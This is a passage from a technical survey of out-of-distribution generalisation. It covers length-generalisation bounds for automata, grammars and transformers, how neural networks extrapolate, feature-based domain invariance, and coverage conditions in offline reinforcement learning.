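All these guarantees assume that no interaction appears only where training has no data. Suppose the trade-fair halls have their own air conditioning, which runs only in hot weather. Demand on hot trade-fair days might then be 14 GW instead of 11, but all eight recorded entries would be the same. Similarly, adding a nonzero multiple of xy to any function changes its value at (1,1) but doesn't change its values or the distribution of labels on the two axes.

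Simchowitz and colleagues use an example of this kind to show that they need their condition on the embeddings. Let a(x) be (1, 0) in the first group and (1, θ) in the second, and define b in the same way. The mean label is then 1 in the three training blocks and 1 + θ² in the missing one. A learner that always predicts 1 has no excess error in training but an excess squared error of θ⁴ in the missing block. The paper gives θ², apparently without squaring the gap. The condition fails because the second feature is zero throughout the first groups and nonzero in the second.

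For θ = 1, this is the earlier example of the unnecessary dimension with the true function and the predictor swapped. The two functions agree on all the training data, so a method that discards the extra dimension is right in one case and wrong in the other. The theorem holds because its assumptions allow only the case where the method is right.

A single record from the missing combination can be enough to decide between two particular candidates. If day-to-day variation is small, one warm weekday would show whether demand is closer to 6 or to 12 GW. But the number of combinations soon becomes too large to test them all. The 38 drugs in the O'Neil screen form 703 pairs and 8,436 triples, and the screen covers 583 of the pairs. An effect that occurs only when three of the drugs are present together would not change any of the screen's measurements.

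## Inputs longer than any seen in training

The drug screens in the last section used a fixed list of drugs, so the number of possible combinations was large but finite. Sums, sentences and computer programs, however, can be arbitrarily long. A network trained to add five-digit numbers may fit its training data perfectly and still fail on six-digit numbers. Yang and colleagues use this example to distinguish a learned pattern from a learned rule.

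Length is a clean test case when the inputs are strings from a finite alphabet and the true function labels each string 0 or 1 without noise. With two symbols, there are 2^(N+1) − 1 strings of length up to N, including the empty one. If the training distribution P gives positive probability to all of these strings and no others, unlimited data determine the label of every string up to length N. If the test distribution Q contains only longer strings, P and Q are singular, and any guarantee has to come from the function class. Limiting the function's slope helps little, because adding a single symbol can change the label.

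### The shortest sufficient training length

In *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization*, Chen, Ma and Li (2025) say that a learner generalises in length if, given all strings up to some length N with their labels, it returns a function that is correct on strings of every length. The N it needs depends on how complicated the true function may be. They therefore fix a measure of complexity, such as the length of the shortest program that computes the function, and assume that only finitely many functions have complexity at most c. The length complexity N(c) is the smallest n for which any two different functions of complexity at most c differ on some string of length n or less.

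This is the identification condition again, and no learner can do better than N(c). If the training strings are all shorter than N(c), two different functions agree on all of them, and the two-function argument applies. With all strings up to length N(c), a learner succeeds by returning the simplest function that fits them. That function is no more complex than the true one, so both have complexity at most c. Since they agree on all strings up to length N(c), they are identical.

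This learner doesn't need to know c, but its user does. N(c) is always finite, so, like the earlier learner that tried functions in a fixed order, this one is right from some length onwards. Without a bound on c, however, nobody may be able to tell when that length has come. (Because of the no-free-lunch theorem, the bounds below need not hold for other orderings, such as difficulty.)

### Finite automata

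A finite automaton has finitely many states and reads a string one symbol at a time. Each symbol either moves it to another state or leaves it in the same one, and it accepts the string if it ends in an accepting state. A two-state automaton can check whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an even number of 1s by switching state at each 1 and ignoring the 0s. Another two-state automaton can check whether the string contains no 1s by leaving its first state at the first 1 and never returning.

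These two rules agree on every string of length 0 or 1, since both accept the empty string and "0" and reject "1". They first differ at length 2, on "11". Chen and colleagues prove that for automata with at most q states, training on strings up to length 2q − 2 suffices, which is length 2 when q = 2.

The formula comes from counting groups of states. The two automata have at most 2q states in total, and two states belong to the same group if the automata give the same answers from them on all remaining strings of length up to k. For k = 0 there are two groups, accepting and rejecting states. (If there is only one, the automata are trivially the same.) Increasing k by one may split some groups. If an increase splits none, no later increase will, because two states that first differ on a string of length k + 2 lead, after its first symbol, to two states that first differ on a string of length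 k + 1. So each increase adds at least one group until the splitting ends. Since the number of groups starts at two and cannot exceed 2q, the splitting ends by k = 2q − 2. If the two starting states are still in the same group then, the automata agree on all strings.

The bound can't be lowered. Suppose one rule accepts a string when its number of 1s is 9, 19, 29 and so on, and another accepts it when that number is 9, 18, 27 and so on. Both rules need ten states, and the shortest string on which they differ is eighteen 1s. A learner trained on all 262,143 strings of length up to 17 therefore can't tell which rule produced its labels.

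### Grammars and undecidable equivalence

No such formula exists for a slightly richer class. A context-free grammar is a list of rules for building strings by replacement. For example, the rules "S becomes aSb" and "S becomes ab" build the strings ab, aabb, aaabbb and so on. The grammar is linear if each replacement contains at most one symbol that still has to be replaced, as in this example.

No program can compute, for every c, a training length that suffices for linear grammars of size at most c. Anyone with such a program could decide whether any two linear grammars build the same strings. They would compute the length for the larger grammar, list all strings up to that length, and check whether both grammars build each one. If the grammars agree on all these strings, they agree on all strings. But it has been known since the 1970s that no algorithm can decide this question for every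 pair of linear grammars.

N(c) is still finite for each c, but no computable function bounds it, not even a tower of exponentials. Chen and colleagues also prove the converse, that if an algorithm can decide whether two functions in the class are equal, then N(c) can be computed. The computation goes through all pairs of functions of complexity at most c and finds the shortest string that separates each unequal pair.

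### Which rules a transformer can continue

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, process a string using attention, which computes weighted averages over the earlier positions at each position. C-RASP is a programming language whose programs count the earlier positions that satisfy a condition, add, subtract and compare these counts, and combine the results with "and" and "not". Researchers use it as a stand-in for transformers because it closely describes what attention can compute, and because short programs are easier to prove things about than millions of parameters.

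A C-RASP program can check whether a string has more a's than b's, or whether its brackets balance. It cannot check whether the number of a's is even, although a two-state automaton can.

*A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) proves that if a rule has such a program, an idealised learner trained on all strings up to length n/2 is right up to length n, once n is large enough. The programs may also use a position's remainder on division by a fixed number, and conditions on nearby positions. Among the transformers that reproduce the true function up to length n/2, the learner chooses one that nearly minimises a penalty on the number of layers and heads (separate attention computations), the numerical precision, the size of the parameters, and attention that depends on the positions themselves. This penalty stays bounded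 as n grows, which leaves only finitely many underlying algorithms. The learner rules out any algorithm that fails on some string once n/2 reaches the length of that string, so eventually only algorithms that are right at every length remain.

Some simple tasks lie outside this class. Huang and colleagues show that when a transformer of this kind reads a string of length 2N, its computation on the second half can depend on the first half only through C·log N bits, where C doesn't depend on N. Those bits can take about N^C different values, but two symbols can form 2^N different first halves. Once N is large enough, two different first halves produce the same bits, so the network can't copy both correctly. Adding n-digit numbers lies outside the class for a similar reason. The network can copy strings in which no symbol occurs twice, because it can find its place by looking for the symbol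 it copied last.

### How long transformers would have to train

The guarantee just described does not specify how long the training strings must be. Chen and colleagues give sufficient lengths for two kinds of C-RASP program. The simplest programs accept a string of length n if a times its number of 1s exceeds bn + d, where a, b and d are whole numbers of size at most T. For these, training strings with lengths on the order of T² suffice. The second kind is a restricted two-layer program that computes K such comparisons at every position and then counts how often each holds. Here the bound is T^O(K), meaning T to a power proportional to K.

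*Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers* (Izzo, Nichani and Lee, 2025) gives bounds for transformers with one or two layers. Part of the proof compares an average over all positions of a long string with the same average over a random sample of those positions. If the sample is large enough, the two averages are close, so a shorter string can stand in for the longer one. This again requires a slope limit, now inside the network, on how fast the output of the rest of the network changes as the averages change.

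Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026), in *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers*, show that without such restrictions there is no computable bound for C-RASP programs, even with two layers. They start from Hilbert's tenth problem: no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients, whether it has a solution in whole numbers. One can break any such equation into steps of the form x = c, x + y = z and x·y = z, and the proof turns each step into a rule about strings. For multiplication, the rule accepts strings such as

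xx zzy ZZY zzy ZZY zzy ZZY,

with 2 x's, 3 y's and 6 z's. A program can enforce the pattern by counting. At every y, the z's must outnumber the Z's by the number of x's, and at every Y the two must be equal, so every block is as long as the block of x's. Joining the rules for all steps gives a program that accepts some string exactly when the equation has a solution. A computable length bound would show how far to search before concluding that the program accepts nothing, and that would solve Hilbert's problem.

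This is consistent with the earlier bounds. Chen and colleagues' two-layer programs can't compare counts with a constant, so they can't express "at no point are there more than four unclosed brackets". The slope limit also rules out such conditions, because one more bracket in a string of a million barely changes any average but can change the answer.

The impossibility result covers transformers that round their numbers to a fixed number of bits everywhere except inside attention. If they round there too, they can count only up to a fixed limit, and there is a computable bound that is exponential in the network's precision, width and depth. Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues show that the bound can't be much smaller, because a one-layer transformer with p-bit precision can accept exactly the strings with at least 2^p a's. For p = 20, this transformer gives the same answers as one that rejects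 everything on all strings shorter than about a million symbols.

| Function class | Measure of complexity | Training length that suffices |
|---|---|---|
| Finite automata | q states | 2q − 2 |
| Linear context-free grammars | size of the grammar | no computable bound |
| C-RASP, simplest programs | largest constant T | order T² |
| C-RASP, two layers, no constant terms | T and number of first-layer comparisons K | T^O(K) |
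| C-RASP, two or more layers | size of the program | no computable bound |
| Transformers with fixed precision throughout | precision, width and depth | exponential |

These worst cases can matter even for strings of moderate length, because errors can begin right after the training range. For example, the rule "at least 51 a's" needs only six binary digits for its constant, and it agrees with "reject everything" on all strings up to length 50.

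### Many short strings or a few long ones

All these results assume that the learner sees every string up to the training length, which for two symbols and length 50 means more than 10¹⁵ strings. Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026), in *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, instead use a random sample and bound the error in terms of both the number and the length of the training strings.

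Their transformers have fixed precision throughout and no position encodings. An automaton can compare the true network with the learned one, moving to a special state when the two disagree. Attention only adds to what the network has seen, so the automaton never returns to a state it has left. Suppose it can change state at most C times. If some string leads to disagreement, deleting every symbol that left the state unchanged gives a string of at most C symbols that also leads to disagreement. Two networks that agree on all strings up to length C therefore agree on all strings.

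With random strings over s equally likely symbols, each symbol changes the state with probability at least 1/s until the automaton reaches a state it can't leave. Let a(K) be the probability of at least C successes in K independent trials that each succeed with probability 1/s. At any test length from K upwards, the probability of disagreement is then at most of order

B / (N·a(K)),

where N is now the number of training strings, K is their maximum length and B grows with the size of the networks. In effect, only N·a(K) of the strings are informative. For s = 2 and C = 20, a(20) is about one in a million, while a(40) is 56%. Doubling the length does as much for the bound as multiplying the number of strings by more than 500,000. Beyond that, longer strings bring little, since a(K) can't exceed 1.

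The rule "all 15 letters of the alphabet have occurred" shows the same effect. A random string of 15 letters contains all of them about three times in a million, so a large sample of such strings may well contain no positive example. About 60% of random strings of length 50 contain all 15. Strings shorter than 15 letters cannot contain them all, so the two-function argument applies outright at those lengths.

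Henry and colleagues trained networks on this rule and two other families using ordinary gradient methods, then tested them at five times the training length. More complicated rules needed more and longer training strings. For the same total number of symbols, fewer but longer strings often worked better. The size of the trained network mattered less than the theory suggests. The researchers kept only runs that fit every training example, as the theory requires, so the results don't show how often training achieves such a fit. They also note that the constants in their bounds are too large to give realistic numbers for particular tasks.

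### Experiments on algorithms and arithmetic

Huang and colleagues trained transformers on strings of length up to 50 and tested them on lengths 51–100 and 101–150, counting an answer as correct only if every step was correct. They chose the training settings by performance on strings up to length 100, so only the 101–150 group is independent of that choice. The tasks were 8 algorithmic problems and 17 sets of strings that finite automata can recognise. They found C-RASP programs for 13 of the 17 sets and proved that none exists for the other four. The transformers generalised to lengths 101–150 on those 13 sets but failed on the other four. Among the algorithmic problems, copying worked when no symbol was repeated and was difficult otherwise.

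Huang and colleagues compared networks that learn a separate vector for each position with networks that get no position information except the order in which they read. Networks without position vectors succeeded on tasks that a C-RASP program can solve without referring to positions. Networks with learned vectors also succeeded on tasks whose programs must refer to positions, such as recognising strings of even length. But a network can't learn a useful vector for position 120 if no training string reaches that position. Huang and colleagues therefore started each training string at a random point within the longer range, so that training covered all the vectors without including any of the longer strings.

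Arithmetic is harder. Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues cite 2021 experiments by Nogueira and colleagues in which models with 50 million to 3 billion parameters learned to add 15-digit numbers but couldn't add 20-digit ones. Models trained on 30-digit numbers could add 60-digit ones, and beyond a certain amount, more data made little difference. This fits the idea that the length of the training examples matters more than their number. The result about addition concerns a single algorithm of fixed size for all lengths, so it is consistent with success up to twice the training length.

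The format of the data also matters. Huang and colleagues mention later work in which certain position encodings and input formats improved addition, and Chen and colleagues add scratchpads, where the model writes out intermediate steps. The copying result suggests one reason. If each digit is labeled with its place, a network can match the digits of two numbers by finding equal labels, as it does when copying a string without repeated symbols.

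Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues point to networks trained on strings of length up to 40 that still worked at length 500, but they add that performance always degrades on long enough strings.

### The idealised learner and gradient training

The learner in these theorems searches through all functions in order of complexity. Nobody can do this for large networks, and even finding the smallest automaton for a set of strings is intractable in general. Gradient training instead adjusts the parameters step by step on a sample, and whether the trained network generalises to longer inputs can depend on the starting parameters and the learning rate.

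The impossibility results also apply to gradient training, because they rest on functions that agree on all the training data. But these results concern the worst function of a given size, so they don't imply failure on any particular task. The positive results are harder to apply to gradient training. Ordinary training doesn't include Huang and colleagues' penalty, although they argue that the usual random starting parameters have a similar effect in wide networks. Henry and colleagues model which functions gradient training favours by drawing parameters at random until they fit the data. This method, which they call an imperfect proxy, favours functions that many parameter settings produce.

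One of the four sets on which transformers failed shows how much generalisation depends on what a learner treats as simple. The alphabet is a, b and e, and the rule accepts a string if its last symbol other than e is b. An automaton with two states can check this, so a learner that prefers small automata needs only strings of length up to 2 to learn the rule. Transformers trained on strings of length up to 50 did not generalise, and no C-RASP program for the rule exists. In earlier experiments, LSTMs performed well on all 17 sets. LSTMs are an older kind of network that updates a fixed-size memory after each symbol, much as an automaton changes state.

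## Neural networks outside the training support

Transformers and LSTMs can fit the same strings and continue them differently, and networks with numerical inputs can likewise fit the same data and predict differently elsewhere. A large enough network can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region arbitrarily well. As a class, networks therefore meet the identification condition only where continuous functions do, which excludes test inputs outside the training support. Outside the support, a network's predictions depend on its design, training and input features. Together these can effectively restrict the network to a much smaller function class than its design alone does.

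### Straight lines away from the training data

Many networks consist of ReLU units, which output a weighted sum of their inputs plus a constant, or 0 if that is negative. With one hidden layer of such units, the network computes

f(x) = Σ aᵢ max(0, wᵢ·x + bᵢ).

Suppose the input moves away from the origin in direction v, so x = tv with t growing. The expression inside unit i is then t(wᵢ·v) + bᵢ, which changes sign at most once. After the last unit switches on or off, f is a straight line in t.

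The last switch could be very far away, so we can infer little from this alone about predictions near the training data. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, prove a rate for infinitely wide networks of this kind, trained on squared loss by gradient descent with infinitesimally small steps. In every direction, the slope of f comes within ε of a constant once t is of order 1/ε. This rate may arise because only units with wᵢ·v close to zero can still switch at distance t, and with random weights the share of such units shrinks like 1/t. In their experiments, the predictions of finite networks of various depths and widths became linear almost immediately outside the training range, where fitted straight lines always explained more than 99% of the variance.

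The final slope may be wrong outside the training range. In the earlier example, demand exceeds its base level by x² megawatts at x °C. A network that continues with the slope at 30 °C predicts demand 1,500 MW above the base level at 40 °C, instead of 1,600 MW. Xu and colleagues found that ReLU networks failed to extrapolate quadratic functions, cosines and square roots. With suitable settings, the networks did extrapolate the sum of the absolute values of the inputs, which is linear along every ray from the origin.

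Linear functions are the favourable case, but a neural network still needs more varied training data to learn them than linear regression does. A ReLU network can represent both x and max(0, x), which agree on all positive inputs, so training on positive inputs alone does not determine its predictions for negative ones. Xu and colleagues prove that their idealised network converges to the true linear function everywhere if the support of P contains a connected set that meets every ray from the origin. When they kept some coordinates positive in training, or held one constant, errors outside the training range were much larger.

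A network can also extrapolate a curved function if its architecture produces curves of the same form. Networks made of tanh units, which level off for large inputs, extrapolated the tanh function when the training range was wide enough. Networks whose units square their input extrapolated quadratics with two layers but not with four, because extra layers produce polynomials of higher degree.

Xu and colleagues use this idea to explain why some graph neural networks, which pass messages between connected points, can find shortest routes in graphs unlike those in training. The distance to a point is the smallest value, over its neighbours, of the neighbour's distance plus the length of the connecting edge. A network that adds up the messages must learn the minimum, which is not linear, whereas one that takes their minimum only has to learn a sum, which is linear. In a similar test with bodies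 moving under gravity, the networks extrapolated better to new masses and distances when one of their inputs was mass times displacement divided by distance cubed. The network could compute this feature from its other inputs, but supplying it leaves only a linear function to learn.

### Drift towards a constant

Neural network predictions often move toward a constant as inputs become less like the training data. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) compare predictions with the best constant, the single prediction that would minimise average training loss if used for every input. For squared loss this is the mean label, and for cross-entropy it is the class frequencies. They tested convolutional networks and transformers on eight datasets with three loss functions. To measure how unfamiliar a test set was, they trained a small model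 to tell its inputs from training inputs. The better this model did, the closer the network's predictions were to the best constant.

Kang and colleagues trace the drift to two properties of trained networks. First, the weights in each layer respond mainly to the few directions that training inputs use. Unfamiliar inputs have smaller components in those directions, so the signal shrinks from layer to layer until the constants added in each layer dominate the output. Second, those constants alone produce roughly the best constant prediction. When they set the signal in a late layer to zero, the output was close to that prediction. They prove a version of the first property for deep ReLU networks without added constants. For networks with a single constant, added in the last layer, they show that its value depends only on the labels of the training examples nearest the decision boundary.

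Ordinary linear regression can produce both straight-line and constant predictions. Each step of gradient descent adds a linear combination of the training inputs to the weights, so if the weights start at zero, any part of a test input that is perpendicular to all training inputs has no effect on the prediction. If the training inputs also average to zero, the fitted constant is the mean label, and the model predicts that mean for any test input perpendicular to all of them. But if a test input lies further out in a direction the training inputs do use, its prediction falls on a straight line. A temperature of 40 °C is an example of the second case, while a sketch shown to a network trained on photographs is probably closer to the first.

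Neither pattern is universal. Kang and colleagues report exceptions, including adversarial inputs (inputs altered to mislead a network), and do not yet know which shifts produce the drift. Their hypothesis is about high-dimensional inputs, and it can fail badly with a single input variable, as the sine function experiment below shows. A network's predictions also don't have to become a straight line right at the edge of the training range, since the networks of Adcock and colleagues became steadily more accurate on curved functions somewhat outside it.

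The loss determines whether the constant is a cautious answer. For example, a classifier with ten equally common classes might earn 1 for a correct answer, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. A blind guess then earns 0.1 − 3.6 = −3.5 on average. Kang and colleagues trained networks to predict these rewards. As inputs became less familiar, the predictions drifted towards −3.5 for every class and 0 for abstaining, so the networks abstained more often. Networks trained only to predict the class almost never abstained.

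### Functions that nearly agree in training

The two-function argument assumed that f and g agree exactly under P. *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, by Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues, extends it to functions that nearly agree. Let ε be the root-mean-square gap between f and g under P, and let the labels have independent normal noise with standard deviation σ. Someone who knows that either f or g is true, and has n training examples, must decide which. For any method, the probability of being right in the less favourable of the two cases is at most

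Φ(√n · ε / (2σ)),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z.

For fixed inputs, the two functions give two lists of n mean labels a distance S apart, where S² = Σ(f(xᵢ) − g(xᵢ))². The best method chooses the list nearer to the observed labels and is right with probability Φ(S/(2σ)). Averaged over the inputs, S² is nε². Since Φ(√s/(2σ)) is concave in s, variation in S² around this average can only lower the probability of success.

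The main example compares sin x with its Taylor polynomial of degree 9. Between −π and π, the gap between the two is about 0.2% of the size of the sine, but between π and 3π it averages about 230. With noise of 0.1, no method based on 1,000 examples from the first interval can guarantee choosing the right function more than about 60% of the time. With 100,000 examples, the bound rises to 99%. More data therefore help only when the functions differ at least slightly on the training interval.

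Aguilar and colleagues also trained networks on exact values of sin x between −π and π. Without noise, the bound does not apply, and the data are in principle enough to distinguish the two functions. One network received x, and another of the same design received sin x and cos x. Both had an average error of 0.3% on the training interval, measured relative to the average size of the true values. Between π and 3π, the error was 155.9% for the network given x and 0.3% for the one given sin x and cos x. Predicting zero, the best constant, would have given an error of 100%, so the first network did worse than one that had drifted all the way to that constant.

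One of the two features is the answer itself, so the experiment shows how much the result depends on the features but not how to find them. If the Taylor polynomial had been the true function beyond π, the network with features would have had an error of 99.8%.

The same thing happened with two large pretrained models whose weights stayed fixed. TabPFN, which makes predictions from tables, had an error of 226.2% with x and 0.1% with the two features. TimesFM, which forecasts time series, had an error of 8.9% without extra features and 1.0% with them. When given values of the Taylor polynomial instead of the sine, TimesFM still continued them as a sine wave, with an error of 9.5% relative to the sine and 99.8% relative to the polynomial. Its design or pretraining evidently favours periodic continuations, so its low error without features doesn't mean that it identified the function from the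 data.

### Domination in feature space

The sine example works because the features turn extrapolation into prediction on familiar inputs. A feature map φ replaces each input x with φ(x), so P and Q each produce a distribution of features. Two conditions together make a predictor based on φ(x) reliable:

1. The training distribution of the features dominates their test distribution.
2. The true function depends on the input only through the features, so that f₀(x) = g(φ(x)) for a single function g on training and test inputs alike.

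Under the second condition, whether such a predictor is wrong at x depends only on φ(x). The earlier results for dominated test distributions therefore apply with the density ratio of the features in place of that of the inputs. For the sine, the uniform distributions on [−π, π] and [π, 3π] are mutually singular, but (sin x, cos x) is uniform on the unit circle under both, so the density ratio of the features is 1.

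Suppose the electricity company has one year of records and wants to forecast demand for the next year, using the date as the input. No date occurs in both years, but the days of the year repeat, apart from leap days. Using the day of the year as the feature therefore satisfies the first condition, with that exception. The second condition fails if demand grows from year to year.

A single year of records can't reveal that growth. Each day of the year occurs only once in it, so any pattern of demand can be written as a function of the day of the year. Similarly, (sin x, cos x) takes each value only once between −π and π, apart from the endpoints, so no training data from that interval can contradict the second condition. A second year of records would show whether days with equal features have equal demand.

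Features can also help by making the true function simple enough for a restricted class to represent, even if the test inputs remain outside the training range. Aguilar and colleagues give three examples. In the first, the true function is x² with noisy labels, and the inputs run from 1 to 2 in training and from 2 to 10 in the test. Taking logarithms of the inputs and labels makes the function a straight line. The second example predicts the rate of change in a simulated chemical reaction. This rate is a linear function of one concentration and the product of two concentrations. The third predicts the orbital periods of real planets. By Kepler's third law, the logarithm of the period is linear in the logarithms of the orbit's size and the star's mass.

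| Task | Do training features cover test features? | Error of a network on raw inputs | Error of a network on the features | Error of least squares on the features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sine | Yes | 155.9% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Square | No | 85.1% | 83.3% | 3.2% |
| Chemical reaction | No | 24.4% | 16.9% | 0.0% |
| Orbital periods | No | 79.0% | 60.9% | 3.8% |

In the last three rows, least squares succeeds because the class of linear functions satisfies the identification condition. A network's fitted function can bend outside the training range, so the network gains little from the same features. TabPFN also failed on the square, with an error of 85.4% even after taking logarithms. The logarithm of x runs from 0 to 0.69 in training and from 0.69 to 2.30 in the test, and TabPFN's predictions stayed within the range of the training labels.

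Aguilar and colleagues trained networks on yeast to predict whether a stretch of DNA codes for part of a protein, then tested them on five other organisms. They scored each network by the probability that it ranks a random coding stretch above a random non-coding one, so guessing scores 0.5. Two networks without biological features scored between 0.45 and 0.82. A third, with features based on the three-letter structure of the genetic code, scored between 0.75 and 0.96. These features also raised the score on yeast, from at most 0.78 to 0.96, so not all of the improvement is due to better extrapolation.

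### Labels from just past the boundary

Cross-validation on the training interval scores candidate features only where they all fit well. Aguilar and colleagues compared it with scoring on a narrow strip just outside that interval. In each of 300 trials, the true function was a sine and the candidates were the sine and cosine features, polynomials of degree 7 and 9, and x alone. Cross-validation selected the sine and cosine features in 244 trials and a polynomial in the other 56. Scoring on the strip selected the sine and cosine features in all 300.

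If the gap between two candidates grows by at least r per unit of distance past the boundary, its mean square on a strip of width δ is at least r²δ²/3. The root-mean-square gap therefore reaches at least ε when δ is √3·ε/r. How well the strip separates the candidates also depends on the noise and the number of labels. Suppose one demand curve rises by 100 MW per degree above 30 °C, another stays flat, and daily noise has a standard deviation of 100 MW. With records from 25 days spread evenly between 30 and 31 °C, one would identify the right curve about 93% of the time.

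The method needs labels from outside the original support, which the two-function argument assumes are unavailable. It also only separates functions that differ within the strip, so it could not distinguish a curve that levels off at 35 °C from one that keeps rising. Aguilar and colleagues propose a second check, which fits a short equation to the features and measures its error outside the training range. This check also requires labels or derivatives from outside that range.

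### Features that are right but insufficient

Aguilar and colleagues conclude that correct features are necessary but not sufficient for extrapolation. Which features are correct depends on the model that uses them, because a regression on a Fourier series can learn a sine wave directly from x. They studied sufficiency using functions that are periodic in each of d coordinates, with the sine and cosine of each coordinate as features. Extrapolation required a model that could represent how the coordinates interact, and enough training examples to cover the possible combinations of features, which is roughly 4^d, or about a million for ten coordinates.

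A simpler case shows why the model matters. The function sin(x)·cos(2x) is a product of two of the features sin(x), cos(x), sin(2x) and cos(2x), but not a linear combination of the four. Least squares on these features had an error of about 82% outside the training range, while a network that could multiply them had an error of 2.5%.

Partly correct features can do harm. With four interacting coordinates, using periodic features for only some of them gave errors of 0.50 to 0.60, compared with 0.35 using none. A period that was wrong by about a tenth did less harm, giving an error of 0.26, compared with 0.008 for the correct period. But on the training range the wrong period had the lower error, 0.004 against 0.008, so anyone choosing by training performance would have picked it.

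### Learned domain-invariant representations

Since good features are hard to design by hand, many methods are designed to learn them from labelled training inputs and unlabelled test inputs. A domain-adversarial network minimises its training error plus a penalty on the distance between the training and test distributions of its features. If the penalty reaches zero, the first of the two conditions for reliable features holds with a density ratio of 1. The second condition, that the label depends on the input only through the features, is not part of the objective and could not be added without test labels.

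In the earlier example of the square, keeping only x₁ fits the training labels and matches the distributions as well as keeping only x₂ does, but it gets every test label wrong. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations*, by Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath, concludes from this example that it is not enough, for this method or any other, to assume that some feature both matches the distributions and determines the label, as x₂ does, because the available data don't show which feature that is.

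Johansson and colleagues bound the test error by three terms:

- the training error, weighted by the density ratio of the features where training features are common enough;
- a penalty for test features that are rare or absent in training;
- the extra test error that arises because the same features go with different labels in training and test.

The learner can estimate the first two terms but not the third. In the square with x₁ as the only feature, the first two are zero and the third is 1. The third term is zero if the feature map is invertible, but an invertible map can't make the training distribution dominate the test distribution if it didn't already. A map can help only if it gives some training and test inputs the same features, and using it assumes that those inputs have the same labels.

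Matching feature distributions can also fail when P dominates Q. Suppose half the training images show cats and half show dogs, while 90% of the test images show cats. If the feature distributions match exactly, any classifier that uses only those features will label the same share of images as dogs in both sets. A classifier that is perfect in training will then label half of the test images as dogs when only 10% are, so it is wrong on at least 40% of all test images. Johansson and colleagues ran experiments on handwritten digits in which some digits never appeared in the test set, and training on the labelled data alone often did better than matching.

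Their alternative is to penalise only missing support. Yifan Wu and colleagues proposed a related relaxation in 2019, which requires the density ratio of the features to be at most 1 + β instead of 1 everywhere. With β = 0.8, the cats and dogs can keep separate features, since cats are 1.8 times as common in the test data as in training. If the label depends only on the features, the classifier's test error is then at most 1.8 times its training error. But neither relaxation helps with the square, where x₁ already has a density ratio of 1.

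Wu and colleagues, who applied the Lebesgue decomposition to network features, separate the same two problems in an exact formula for the test error. One part of the formula measures how the distribution of the features changes, and another measures how the labels change for given features. Domain-adversarial training reduces only the first part.

In a well-known success, a network trained on plain handwritten digits learns to recognise digits printed over photographs. Johansson and colleagues cite accuracies above 55% for training on the plain digits alone, above 80% with unlabelled test images and above 95% with labelled ones. According to Wu and colleagues, matching the feature distributions of the two sets works because the shape of the digit is the only thing the sets have in common. A flexible enough network could also match the distributions by giving test 3s the features of training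 5s, so the explanation assumes that training does not find such solutions.

Several training distributions make the second condition partly testable, as a second year of records did for the day of the year. Invariant risk minimisation is a method for finding features for which the same predictor is best in every training distribution. Wu and colleagues note that it ignores changes in how common the features are, and that features that meet this criterion in every training distribution may not meet it in a new one.

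A domain-invariant representation is therefore only as trustworthy as our reasons for believing that the label doesn't depend on what it discards. Sometimes those reasons come from outside the data. Aguilar and colleagues trained a network to detect tumours in tissue images from three hospitals. On the ranking score used for DNA, it reached about 0.998 on images from the same hospitals but only 0.754 at another hospital that stains its samples differently. Converting all images to a common stain raised the second score to 0.984 without using any information about the new hospital's images as a group. Standardising the colours of each image separately worked about as well (0.987), while applying one random colour change to all images lowered the score to 0.631. Discarding stain differences is justified because pathologists know that the choice of stain does not determine whether the tissue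 contains a tumour.

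## Coverage in reinforcement learning and language-model training

When people use predictions to make decisions, the predictions help to determine the test distribution Q, which so far has been fixed before anyone chose a predictor. Suppose the electricity company predicts its profit under 1,000 tariffs and adopts the one with the highest prediction. If all the tariffs are equally profitable and the predictions have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 1 million euros, the chosen tariff will on average earn 3.2 million euros less than predicted. If some tariffs have hardly ever been tried, their predictions have the largest errors, so the company will tend to choose one of them.

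### Offline reinforcement learning and concentrability

In reinforcement learning, the learner looks for a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. Every action earns a reward and leads to a new state, and this repeats for H steps (the horizon). The value of a policy is its expected total reward. For example, a company that runs a large battery decides every hour whether to charge or discharge it, given the current price and charge level.

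Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy using only records of earlier decisions. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (Jiang and Xie, 2025) mentions medical treatment and online education as applications, because trial and error on real patients or students can have serious consequences. P is the distribution of state-action pairs in the records, and Q is the distribution of pairs the new policy will encounter. Q can differ from P in states as well as actions, since new actions lead to new states.

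Importance sampling can reweight whole sequences of decisions, but the density ratios of the individual actions multiply. If past operators chose between two actions at random, a deterministic policy has a ratio of 2 at each step and 2³⁰, about a billion, after 30 steps. Jiang and Xie point out that such large ratios can make an easy problem look hopeless. If there is only one state, the learner only has to estimate the average reward of each action, which a modest dataset allows.

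Theorists therefore usually compare state-action pairs instead of sequences. The concentrability coefficient is the smallest C for which

Q(s, a) ≤ C·P(s, a)

for every state s, every action a and every distribution Q that some policy can produce at some step. It extends the earlier bound on the density ratio from one test distribution to all those the learner might bring about. Chen and Jiang (2019), in *Information-Theoretic Considerations in Batch Reinforcement Learning*, prove that without a limit on C, sample-efficient learning is impossible in general.

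### Covering all policies or one good policy

Requiring the data to cover every policy is often excessive. *Provably Good Batch Reinforcement Learning Without Great Exploration* (2020) gives the example of a choice between a good and a bad action, where the records mostly contain the good one. If the bad action makes up 0.1% of the records, the policy that always takes it has a density ratio of 1,000, so C is 1,000. The policy that always takes the good action has a density ratio of only 1.001.

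Whether coverage of one good policy is enough depends on how the learner chooses. Suppose it has an estimate v̂(π) of each policy's value v(π), and knows that the estimate is off by at most u(π). If it picks the policy π̂ with the highest estimate, then for any other policy π,

v(π̂) ≥ v(π) − u(π) − u(π̂).

The last term can be huge, since π̂ may be a policy that the records barely cover. A pessimistic learner instead picks the policy with the highest v̂(π) − u(π), which gives

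v(π̂) ≥ v̂(π̂) − u(π̂) ≥ v̂(π) − u(π) ≥ v(π) − 2u(π).

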